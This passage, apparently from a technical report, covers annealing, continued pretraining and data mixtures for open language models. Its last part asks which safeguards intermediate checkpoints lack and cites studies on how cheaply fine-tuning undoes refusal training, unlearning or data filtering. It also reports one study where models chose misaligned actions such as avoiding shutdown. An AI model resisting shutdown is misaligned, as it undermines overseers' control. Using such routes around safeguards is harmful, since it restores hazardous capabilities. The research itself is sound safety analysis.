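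The stage could be this short partly because the cosine schedule had already lowered the learning rate most of the way. A checkpoint still at its full learning rate would probably need a longer stage. For Arcee AI's TrueBase, a decay over one trillion tokens, a tenth of its ten trillion, would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 40 times as much as one OLMo 2 7B anneal.

The mixture also changed. Web pages made up 95% of the pretraining text but only 47% of the 50 billion tokens, and AI2 filtered those pages more strictly. Mathematics rose from under 1% to 21%, much of it written by other language models. Instructions with answers made up 17%, and the rest came from academic papers, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites.

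The table gives scores in percent before and after the stage. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and DROP tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic.

| Model | Average of ten tests | MMLU | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 31.9 → 43.7 | 26.9 → 44.3 | 50.1 → 54.7 | 25.1 → 34.0 | 3.3 → 43.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.0 → 62.9 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 |
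| OLMo 2 13B | 58.9 → 68.3 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 37.3 → 75.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 66.3 → 73.3 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 | 57.2 → 74.3 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

After mid-training, the 7B model had a higher average score than the 13B model had before mid-training. But GSM8K and DROP account for almost two thirds of the 7B model's improvement. On three tests that AI2 set aside while choosing the data (AGIEval, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA), the 7B model gained only 3.4 to 5.8 points. The average gain was also smaller for larger models, falling from 11.8 points at 1B to 7.0 at 32B.

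### How much comes from the new text

AI2 ran further 50-billion-token anneals from the 7B checkpoint to separate the effect of the falling learning rate from that of the training text. In the table, "written answers" means tests where the model must write an answer rather than choose one. The last column covers 200 GSM8K problems that AI2 used to choose data.

| Text used in the anneal | Multiple choice | Written answers | MMLU | 200 GSM8K problems |
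|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 69.6% | 63.2% | 59.8% | 28.5% |
| Same mixture as pretraining | 74.0% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 27.0% |
| Filtered web, code and reference text | 75.2% | 63.8% | 63.1% | 28.5% |
| Filtered web and reference text, more mathematics | 75.7% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus instructions | 75.7% | 70.2% | 63.1% | 46.5% |

Annealing on the old mixture produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on multiple choice, but the whole gain in mathematics came from new text. An outsider with no special data can therefore expect annealing to make the model better in general, but not to add new skills. The last column covers only 200 problems, so the gap between 52.0% and 46.5% could easily be chance.

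Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, show how much the late text shapes a model. They ran 100-billion-token anneals with deliberately lopsided mixtures and compared them with the final one:

| Mixture | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, questions and instructions | 66.3% | 78.1% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 11.9% |
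| Web, mathematics, code and worked reasoning | 62.5% | 69.6% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 35.6% |
| Final mixture | 66.4% | 77.4% | 73.1% | 57.3% | 31.2% |

Leaving mathematics and code out of the final stage's text halved the mathematics score and brought almost no improvement elsewhere. Leaving out questions and instructions raised mathematics and code scores by a few points but lowered scores on the other tests by up to eight points. The final stage mostly improves performance on the subjects and formats in its text.

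### What the stage cost for OLMo 3

The 7B and 32B OLMo 3 models each had a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens. AI2 trained two versions of the 32B model side by side, each on 512 H100 GPUs. With merging and testing, this took about a day and a half, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. At Ettinger and colleagues' rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the stage cost about $74,000. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens had cost nearly $2 million at the same rate.

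At the same speed, one 50-billion-token anneal of a 7B model would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000. A university group can afford that, and Banaei's group at KTH has rerun this stage for OLMo 2 1B.

These figures exclude the search for a good mixture. For mathematics alone, AI2 considered 25 sources and evaluated them in 80 short anneals. It also ran five rounds of full-length trials, and the average score rose from 49.7% in the first round to 53.1% in the fifth. An outsider can reuse the published mixture without repeating this work, but has to do a similar search to get a model for medicine or law.

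### Comparing datasets with short anneals

Developers use short anneals, which AI2 calls microanneals, for that search because a small dataset has a visible effect when the learning rate is falling. They usually mix the candidate dataset with about the same amount of ordinary web text, train on the mixture from a fixed checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to zero, and then test the model.

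A short final stage can improve a model with relatively few tokens. In one OLMo 2 test, training on 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, raised the score on the 200 GSM8K problems from 28.5% to 63.5%. At OLMo 3's training speed, this training would take about 23 GPU-hours. The 19 microanneals for OLMo 2 used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than the 7B model's three final anneals combined.

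The format of training data can matter as much as its content. Training on TinyGSM, a collection of school mathematics problems with solutions written as computer code, lowered the GSM8K score to 25.0%. When AI2 had a language model rewrite the solutions in ordinary English, the score rose to 65.5%.

An outsider can run the same tests with only the weights, the learning rate and some text. They don't need the original data order, because the tests compare the new runs only with each other. A checkpoint from the flat part of a warmup-stable-decay schedule is especially convenient because researchers can start any number of decays from it, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. AI2 has published a 10-billion-token sample of the OLMo 3 mid-training mixture, which could serve as a control.

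Such a control matters because annealing raises many scores whatever the text. For OLMo 3, AI2 therefore compared most candidate datasets with an anneal of the same length on web text alone. Against this baseline, a dataset of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised MMLU from 55.6% to 58.8% but lowered GSM8K from 22.4% to 21.2%. A dataset of worked reasoning raised GSM8K from 18.4% to 26.8% but lowered MMLU from 55.2% to 53.7%.

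A low benchmark score can come from a scoring failure rather than bad data. When AI2 included the special markers that separate chat turns in the training data, the model's GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to zero. The model had learned to write the markers in its answers, and the scoring software could no longer parse those answers.

Short tests can also understate a dataset's value, which might lead someone to drop a useful source. The model gained 5.0 points on HumanEval with 5 billion tokens of CraneCode, a collection of rewritten Python code, but 13.5 points with 12.5 billion tokens.

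Luo and colleagues compared datasets with an even smaller model. For each candidate dataset, they continued training a 0.6B checkpoint for 8.4 billion tokens, slowly raising the dataset's share from zero to 80%. For large web collections with quality scores, they tested several slices separately. The top slice of one collection ranked third on average, while a slice from a quarter of the way down ranked eleventh, so they kept only about the best 5%. They still chose the final proportions by hand, and they did not repeat the whole comparison at 2B to see whether the ranking held.

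### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging checkpoints, like annealing, reduces the effect of the weights' oscillation. If the checkpoints lie on different sides of a better solution, their average lies closer to it.

AI2 averaged the final checkpoints of separate runs. For six candidate OLMo 2 mixtures, the average of three anneals scored 0.3 to 2.0 points higher on multiple choice than the best single anneal. On one mixture, however, averaging lowered the score on 200 GSM8K problems from 60.5% to 43.0%, which contradicts Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that averaging always does at least as well as any single run. For OLMo 3, averaging two runs of the 32B model improved mathematics by 2.9 points over one run and 1.6 over the other. Early tests at 7B showed no similar gain, so AI2 released a model from a single run at that size.

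For Puro-2B, Luo and colleagues averaged checkpoints from one run, which takes almost no extra compute. They stopped lowering the learning rate at step 218,000 and held it constant until the run ended at step 222,569. They then averaged six checkpoints from the last 469 steps (about 3 billion tokens) with equal weights.

They averaged the weights but not the optimizer states. The averaged model doesn't correspond to any single step of the run, so none of the saved states matches it, and anyone who trains it further has to start with a new optimizer state.

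The team also tried averaging under other conditions. The scores are averages over 15 tests:

| Late part of the run | Last checkpoint | Averaged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled text, full decay | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Best text last, full decay | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Best text last, constant rate from step 215,000 | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| Best text last, constant rate from step 218,000 | 57.1% | 57.8% |

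Averaging helped only when the learning rate had stayed constant, because after a full decay the swings were already small. The best average beat the best fully decayed model by 0.6 points, which could be chance, since the team ran each version once.

The result also doesn't show that averaging can replace annealing. By step 218,000, the learning rate had already fallen to about 4% of its value at the start of the decay. The branch from step 215,000, where the rate was higher, ended with a lower score even after averaging. Someone with a checkpoint at the full learning rate should still anneal it.

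### When the late text contains the test

Benchmark questions often appear in training text, and they distort scores most when they appear near the end of a run, because the model has little time to forget them. A short final stage on text full of questions and answers can therefore easily produce misleading scores.

AI2 measured the effect of benchmark contamination on OLMo 3 by running the final 100-billion-token anneal twice, once with text matching the benchmarks removed and once with it left in. Scores on DROP, the reading test SQuAD and a set of harder mathematics problems were clearly higher with the contaminated text. Other scores barely changed. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after training on the cleaned text, perhaps because the leaked copies had a different format from the test.

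Much of the contamination was in FLAN, a collection of instructions built partly from existing benchmarks. AI2 had reused this FLAN subset from OLMo 2 with the same cleaning, so some of OLMo 2's 20-point gain on DROP may come from training on DROP's own examples rather than from better reading comprehension.

Contamination may also explain part of the advantage that Puro-2B gained from putting its best text last. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt it is the whole explanation, because the advantage persisted after fine-tuning. That is weak evidence, because Banaei's group found that traces of training documents can survive post-training.

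Contamination does not always raise scores much. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) deliberately added material from its own test of writing step-by-step instructions to a 7B model's training data, and the model's score rose by only 3 points. Open-ended answers are harder to memorize than a letter or a number. For tests with short answers, an outsider should search the final-stage text for the questions before training, because removing them afterwards means running the anneal again.

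## Extending a run with new data

A final stage like AI2's uses 50 or 100 billion tokens, but teaching a model a new language or specializing it in code can take several trillion. At that scale, the main reason to start from a published checkpoint is to reuse the computation its developer has already done.

### Inherited and added compute

Inherited compute is what the developer spent up to the checkpoint, and added compute is what the extender spends afterwards. By the usual formula, Arcee AI's pre-anneal checkpoint TrueBase contains

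6 × 13 billion active parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The remaining seven trillion tokens of the Trinity Large run took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.33 × 10²⁴. An outsider with equally good text could therefore repeat this part of the run with 41% of the total compute. Annealing TrueBase on 100 billion tokens would take only 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1% of the compute used to train the checkpoint.

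Those seven trillion tokens did more than lengthen the run. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, divide the training text into three phases in the ratio 13:4:3, with more mathematics and code in the later ones. By that ratio, the first phase lasted about 11 trillion tokens, so Arcee AI saved TrueBase shortly before the mixture first changed. The scores of the two base models differ most in mathematics and in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

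| Test | TrueBase, 10T tokens | Base, 17T tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| MMLU | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 48.2% | 65.2% |
| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | 81.0% | 88.6% |

The extra tokens, the better text and the falling learning rate all contributed to these gains, and the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. An outsider who extends TrueBase with ordinary web text shouldn't expect the same gains from the same amount of computation.

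The formula also leaves out several things, including the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. The published layer sizes imply that this part adds up to about a fifth during Trinity Large's pretraining. Training the model afterwards on windows of 256,000 tokens could take up to three times the computation the formula gives. One pass over the 117 billion tokens the team collected for this stage would take between 9 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² FLOP.

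Preparing for the run also took a lot of work and compute. The data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity models, mostly by having language models rephrase web pages. The Trinity team also trained two smaller models on ten trillion tokens each to test the recipe, which took another 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The team abandoned the first few runs of the large model after some of its experts stopped receiving tokens. Anyone who extends the run benefits from this work, so the formula understates how much a checkpoint saves.

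The FLOP count also understates the hardware needed to extend the run, because it depends on the 13 billion active parameters, while the GPUs have to hold all 398 billion. At about 10 bytes per parameter with Muon, the weights and optimizer state take up 4 terabytes, which would fill 50 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each before training starts. A small laboratory could have the budget for the computation in a short anneal but too few GPUs to hold the model.

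### Extending compared with retraining

The alternative is to train a new model from scratch on the old and new text together. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the two approaches. They again continued training Pile models on SlimPajama (300 billion tokens) or German web text (200 billion), this time including a 10B model for SlimPajama. They trained the control models from scratch on the Pile mixed with the new text, using 600 billion tokens for the SlimPajama mixture and 500 billion for the German one.

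The continued runs re-warmed the learning rate and also used replay, mixing some of the original training text into the new text. In the main comparison, replay made up 5% of each batch for SlimPajama and 25% for German. Replayed tokens took the place of new ones without lengthening the runs, so the German model trained on only 150 billion German tokens.

Each cell gives the extended model first and the retrained model second:

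| Comparison | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the new text | Average on English tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10B model, SlimPajama, 5% replay | 1.79 / 1.72 | 2.00 / 2.02 | 47.7% / 48.0% |
| 405M model, SlimPajama, 5% replay | 2.23 / 2.17 | 2.51 / 2.53 | 35.1% / 34.3% |
| 405M model, German, 25% replay | 2.33 / 2.26 | 1.16 / 1.25 | 32.5% / 32.4% |

Updating the existing model took 50% of the computation of retraining in the English case and 40% in the German case. For the 10B model, that was about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP instead of 3.5 × 10²². Updating uses less computation only if the first model already exists, because the extended model used as much as the retrained one when its original training is included.

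Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that extending a run matches retraining. On average it nearly does, but the averages combine slightly lower loss on the new text with slightly higher loss on the old. The extended 10B model's loss on the Pile, the old text, rose from 1.75 to 1.79, while the retrained model reached 1.72. The largest benchmark gap is on MMLU, where the retrained 10B model scored 37.8% and the extended one 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They attribute this to the limited amount of training and point to a later project that used similar methods and improved its MMLU score. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it.

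The evidence for a change of language is weaker. The German comparison covers only models with 405 million parameters, which did little better than chance on most German tests. The one useful test was a German version of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short text. The extended model scored 31.0% and the retrained one 30.5%. Each run also used only one random seed.

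### How much old text to replay

Without replay, the 405M model's loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56 after the German training. A little replay prevented much of this damage:

| Share of replay | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

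Replaying 1%, or two billion tokens, cut forgetting by about half and hardly affected the German loss. Going from 25% to 50% replay lowered the Pile loss by only another 0.09 and raised the German loss by 0.06. The model forgot less on SlimPajama even without replay, because SlimPajama is closer to the Pile, and 1% replay lowered its Pile loss from 2.44 to 2.26.

The best share depends on how different the new text is and how much the extender values the old abilities. Differences between shares appear early in training, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest trying several in short runs first. They also found that the extender should mix the new sources together, because training a model on SlimPajama one source at a time gave poor results.

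Replay is simplest when the developer has published the original training text. Someone extending a Pythia or OLMo model can sample from the training files and doesn't need to keep the data in its original order. In preliminary tests by Ibrahim's team, shuffling the replayed text made no noticeable difference.

Anyone extending a run whose training data is undisclosed has to find a substitute. Wang and colleagues used RedPajama, a public dataset, in place of Llama 3.2 1B's unknown training data, and their formula fitted and predicted the model's loss curves well during continued pretraining. This supports using public web text to monitor forgetting, but it doesn't show that replaying such text protects everything the model learned from its real training data, which may have included licensed books or private code. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the model itself could generate text for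 replay, but they didn't test this.

### When the old loss can't come back

Loss on the old text usually rises when the new training begins. It sometimes falls again later because the model is still getting better at language in general. Wang and colleagues asked when this loss can return to its starting level without replay.

Wang and colleagues compare the extended model with a hypothetical one trained only on the new text from the beginning. The hypothetical model also learns something about the old text, and its loss there eventually levels off. With enough training, the extended model's loss on the old text approaches the same value. If that loss was higher than this value at the switch to the new text, it can return to its level at the switch. If it was already lower, the model had passed what they call the critical point, and further training on the new text can't bring the loss back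 down to that level.

Their formula for the loss, given earlier, leads to the same condition. At the switch, the loss on the old text is

L₀ + A × (S₁ᵒˡᵈ)^(−α) − C₁ × S₂ᵒˡᵈ

After endless further training, it approaches

L₀ − C₁ × S₂ᵒˡᵈ − C₂ × S₂ⁿᵉʷ + B

The second value is lower than the first only if

A × (S₁ᵒˡᵈ)^(−α) + C₂ × S₂ⁿᵉʷ > B

The first term is the improvement that more training could still bring, the second is the gain from annealing on the new text, and B is the lasting harm from the change of text. The first term shrinks as pretraining gets longer. With the constants fitted earlier for the 594M model and a learning rate of 0.0002, it is 0.20 after 20,000 steps and 0.11 after 60,000. If B were 0.15 and the learning rate stayed constant, only the earlier checkpoint could recover its old loss.

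The earlier checkpoint can recover only because its loss was worse to start with, and both checkpoints would approach the same final loss, so its recovery is no reason to prefer it. In practice, replay is more necessary when extending a heavily trained model.

Ibrahim's results fit this account. A 405M model trained only on German had a loss of 3.97 on the Pile, and one trained only on SlimPajama had a loss of 2.51. The model pretrained on the Pile was already at 2.17, so it was probably past the critical point for both collections. Replay changes the training text and therefore the level at which the loss settles. With 50% replay during the SlimPajama run, the loss on the Pile ended at 2.16, just below where it had started.

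Wang and colleagues call recovery past the critical point "unattainable" in their analysis but only "unlikely" in their summary. "Unlikely" fits the evidence better, because their models were small and they had to estimate the limit of endless training from a fitted curve.

### DeepSeek-Coder-V2

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this approach on a much larger model of its own. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company took an intermediate checkpoint of its general model DeepSeek-V2, trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 6 trillion. The larger version of the resulting model has 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active.

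Training the checkpoint had taken about 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the extension added 7.6 × 10²³, so more than half of the finished model's computation came after the change of training data. Extending the checkpoint still took 41% less computation than training from scratch on all 10.2 trillion tokens would have.

The new mixture was 60% code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary language from DeepSeek-V2's own training text. The replayed ordinary language came to 1.8 trillion tokens, six times as many as the whole Pile run in Ibrahim's experiments. Zhu and colleagues had collected only 1.17 trillion tokens of code and related text, so they had to go through it about three times to fill 60% of the run.

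DeepSeek-Coder-V2 reports large improvements in code and mathematics, with general language performance comparable to DeepSeek-V2's. It doesn't compare the result with a model trained from scratch on the same mixture, so it is unknown whether the early general training helped or hindered the later specialization. The 30% replay probably helped preserve general abilities, but the paper doesn't test other shares at this scale.

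The learning rate at the switch is also uncertain. Ibrahim describes the checkpoint as undecayed, but Zhu and colleagues call it only "intermediate". Their paper lists a cosine schedule with 2,000 warm-up steps but doesn't specify whether the second part of the run began with another warm-up.

Unlike an outsider, DeepSeek owned the checkpoint and the old training text, and it knew the settings of the original run.

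### Starting from someone else's model

Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its programming model Composer 2 by extending Kimi K2.5, a published Moonshot AI model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5 after testing several models on their knowledge of programming and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's state.

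Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", but people also use that term for any model they train further, so the term alone doesn't show whether Cursor started with the weights from before or after Moonshot's post-training.

Cursor's continued pretraining used mostly code. Most of it ran with windows of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase at 256,000 and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks came last. Every 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining would have added about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. Cursor used AdamW for the continued pretraining, but Moonshot had trained the earlier Kimi K2 with Muon, so the project may be a large example of switching optimizers.

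The finished model scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software bugs, but that score doesn't show how much of the result came from the new text and how much from reinforcement learning. Cursor came closer to separating the two effects in a smaller experiment. It continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for three different lengths of time, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on code also earned higher rewards. Three versions of one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that longer continued pretraining can still improve results after reinforcement learning.

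Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, built models for legal, tax and news work from the finished weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) calls the larger one an "instruction-tuned reasoning model", so Alibaba had already post-trained it. Thomson Reuters updated all of that model's weights through further mid-training and post-training, on no more than 368 GPUs.

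The final run of the large model took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and reusable software. An extension budget based only on the final run's cost would be too low by a factor of almost 90.

In the company's own tests, the average score rose from the Qwen model's 73.0% to 78.5%. On a benchmark of multi-step legal tasks, the score rose from 70.6% to 85.7%. But in the report's own table, coding fell from 43.9% to 39.9% and factual accuracy from 76.2% to 73.7%, which gives some reason to doubt the report's claim that its method almost completely eliminates forgetting.

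Because they started from finished weights, Chen and colleagues could build on a model that already followed instructions and used tools. With a checkpoint like TrueBase, they would have had more room to improve the model by annealing on legal text, but would have had to add those abilities themselves. For a company that wants a working assistant within months, the finished model may be the better start even if its loss on new text ends up slightly higher.

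### What an extender can't change cheaply

Some properties of a model are easy to change late in training. DeepSeek extended the context window to 128,000 tokens in two stages of 1,000 steps each. This took about 75 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the six trillion it used to extend the run. It also trained the smaller version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to fill in missing code. Cursor added new layers that predict several tokens ahead and make the model faster to run. It began training these layers from scratch on a checkpoint from the middle of its own continued pretraining.

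The architecture is harder to change because the weights only work in the network they were trained for. Trinity Large has 60 layers, most of which route each token through four of 256 experts. An outsider who wants a wider model, or experts of a different size, can't simply copy the weights across. Researchers can add layers to an existing model, but the new layers need training too. Ibrahim and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to grow a model during continued pretraining.

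Even small changes to the training method can cause problems late in a run. Sirovatka and colleagues had planned to use z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the model's raw output values from growing too large, but a bug set its strength to zero. When they turned it on partway through, they had to use a hundredth of the planned strength because higher strengths made training unstable.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is also hard to change once training has begun. Every token has its own row of weights in the model's input and output layers, so a new tokenizer makes many of those rows useless. The Trinity team had to choose its tokenizer before the multilingual part of the training text was ready. It handles English very well but averages only 1.26 Korean characters per token, compared with 1.72 for the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so the same Korean text takes about 37%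 more tokens. An outsider who extends TrueBase with Korean text would need about 37% more computation per page, and the finished model would need the same extra computation to read or write Korean.

New text can add knowledge and weaken earlier behaviors, but it also can't undo the training on the trillions of tokens that came before. Chen and colleagues present Thomson as a way for institutions to control their own AI, but acknowledge that they have no control over the data used to train the Qwen models. Anyone who needs a model that has never trained on a certain kind of text has to find a checkpoint from before that text entered the training data, or start again from random weights.

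## Which safeguards an earlier checkpoint contains

A checkpoint's weights depend only on the training that came before it. Write w₀ for the random starting weights and Δ for the change made at each step. After step t, the weights are

wₜ = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ

If a developer keeps a kind of text out of every batch, no checkpoint of the run has been trained on it, so the safeguard covers them all. If the developer adds a safeguard after step T, it changes only the later weights, so checkpoints saved up to step T lack it.

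### Safeguards by stage

| Safeguard | When it enters | Does an intermediate checkpoint have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pretraining data | From the first step | Yes |
| Changes to mid-training data | Near the end of pretraining | Only if saved after mid-training began |
| Refusal training | Post-training | No |
| Removal of knowledge | After pretraining | No |
| Terms attached to the download | At publication | If the developer attaches them |

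Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning tries to make a trained model forget a subject. Both apply only to the finished model's weights.

According to Xu and colleagues, the Apertus team removed personal information from the Apertus 1.0 training text and left out websites whose owners had opted out. Training towards the Apertus charter, a published statement of the principles the model should follow, comes only in the last stages. An intermediate checkpoint has therefore been trained on the filtered text but not towards the charter.

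Safeguards added through mid-training data are the easiest to overlook, because the result still counts as a base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that included synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The team gave the model questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% without the documents. On questions the team had written no matching documents for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

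Most of the benefit remained when the team added the documents only in mid-training, the last tenth of the run. A developer who takes this easier route gets a safer finished base model, but the pre-anneal checkpoint lacks the safeguard.

### Filtering from the first step

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. *Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9B models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing data. The filter looked for terms associated with dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could serve both medicine and weapons. The strong version dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged annealing documents and restored the harmless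 ones. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

The team measured the effect on questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. A model that guessed would score 25% on both tests. In the first, the model sees all the answers together, and in the second, the software scores each answer separately.

| Model | Answers shown together | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
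|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then weak filter in annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed about half of the measurable knowledge on the first test and nearly all of it on the second, with little effect on general ability. The higher general score in the last row comes almost entirely from one reading test.

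O'Brien's team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it soon undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a harmful subject.

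However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their number of tokens is small in absolute terms, but expect suitable training text to be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used and its related tests had cost their creators over $200,000.

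A filter also can't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions.

Later studies disagree about how durable filtering is. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods worked better as models grew, and token filtering withstood fine-tuning about ten times as well as a leading unlearning method.

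Maiwald's team removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters and tested the results. Filtering's effect again grew with model size. But further training on viral proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, and the team concludes that the filter is not durable.

These results are more consistent than the studies' conclusions suggest. Filtering outlasts every late safeguard that the studies compared it with, but someone who has the right data can still sometimes reverse it with few resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) overstates the case for filtering when it argues that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated", since such a capability can still be taught. It also recommends combining filtering with other defences, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information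 that a user supplies, and because researchers don't yet know which training text leads to which capabilities.

 

O'Brien's team also published filtered checkpoints from before annealing. These checkpoints were never trained on the removed documents, but the team ran its fine-tuning tests only on later versions. An unannealed model may relearn the removed material faster, since less annealed models adapted better to new text in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

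Anyone who extends a filtered checkpoint has to filter the new text too. Even O'Brien's narrowest filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, so 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text would contain very roughly a billion tokens that the filter would remove.

### Knowledge and behaviour

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering training data builds more durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost anywhere in the data.

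Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that training only on safe text can make a model less safe. They trained 1.7B models on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text and adding examples of refusals and rewritten harmful passages after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. Another model trained on safe text throughout. When generating text in the usual way, that model was the most likely of all the base models to continue a harmful prompt, and the models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% were the least likely.

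A developer who followed this result would therefore publish early checkpoints from the safe-text phase, before the model had trained on any refusals.

### Two ways to release an early checkpoint

Arcee AI presents the absence of late training stages as TrueBase's main attraction. The company recommends the checkpoint for interpretability research, for studying how the model routes tokens to its experts, and for fine-tuning "from a clean base", but also warns of raw or unstable behaviour. VentureBeat adds that companies in highly regulated industries could audit the model and align it to their own requirements without inheriting the behaviour of a chat model.

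"Clean" here means free of instruction data and alignment. Language models had rephrased much of the Trinity training text, so the model didn't learn only from human writing, and an auditor would still have to examine that text. Under its permissive licence, Arcee AI also gets no record of who is using the checkpoint or for what.

The Apertus team instead keeps its major intermediate checkpoints, and those from the separate post-training stages, behind the same login gate as the final models. The gate records each user's agreement to the acceptable-use policy and lets the team send updates to people who deploy the model.

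Terms are the only safeguard in the table that a developer can add to an old checkpoint without changing its weights, but they don't affect how the model behaves. An Apertus checkpoint from before post-training has had no more refusal training than TrueBase, and if someone reposts a copy elsewhere, that copy is no longer gated.

### How much an earlier checkpoint adds

Many developers already publish their final base model, which hasn't been through refusal training either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the final Instruct model did so 3.9% of the time.

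Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in a published chat model, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Someone who wants a model without refusals therefore gains little from a checkpoint saved a few trillion tokens earlier, which is usually also less capable.

The earlier checkpoint matters more when the developer publishes no base model. It is then the only version without refusal training that outsiders can download, so they don't have to weaken the chat model's refusal training themselves. It also matters when the finished base model has a safeguard from mid-training, like the one Tice's team tested, or when the developer restricts access to the final model but not to the checkpoint.

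Knowledge removal is the most important case for the future. At present an earlier checkpoint adds little in this case too, because a short period of fine-tuning usually restores the knowledge. Rathi and Radford attribute this to the difficulty of removing a capability that a model learned in pretraining. If researchers found a durable method, a published checkpoint from before the removal would still contain the knowledge. Developers who publish earlier weights therefore give away more as safeguards applied late in training improve.

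An earlier checkpoint can also be safer. If hazardous material is concentrated in the scientific text used for mid-training, a checkpoint from before that stage will contain less hazardous knowledge.

### Tracing a harmful trait to its origin

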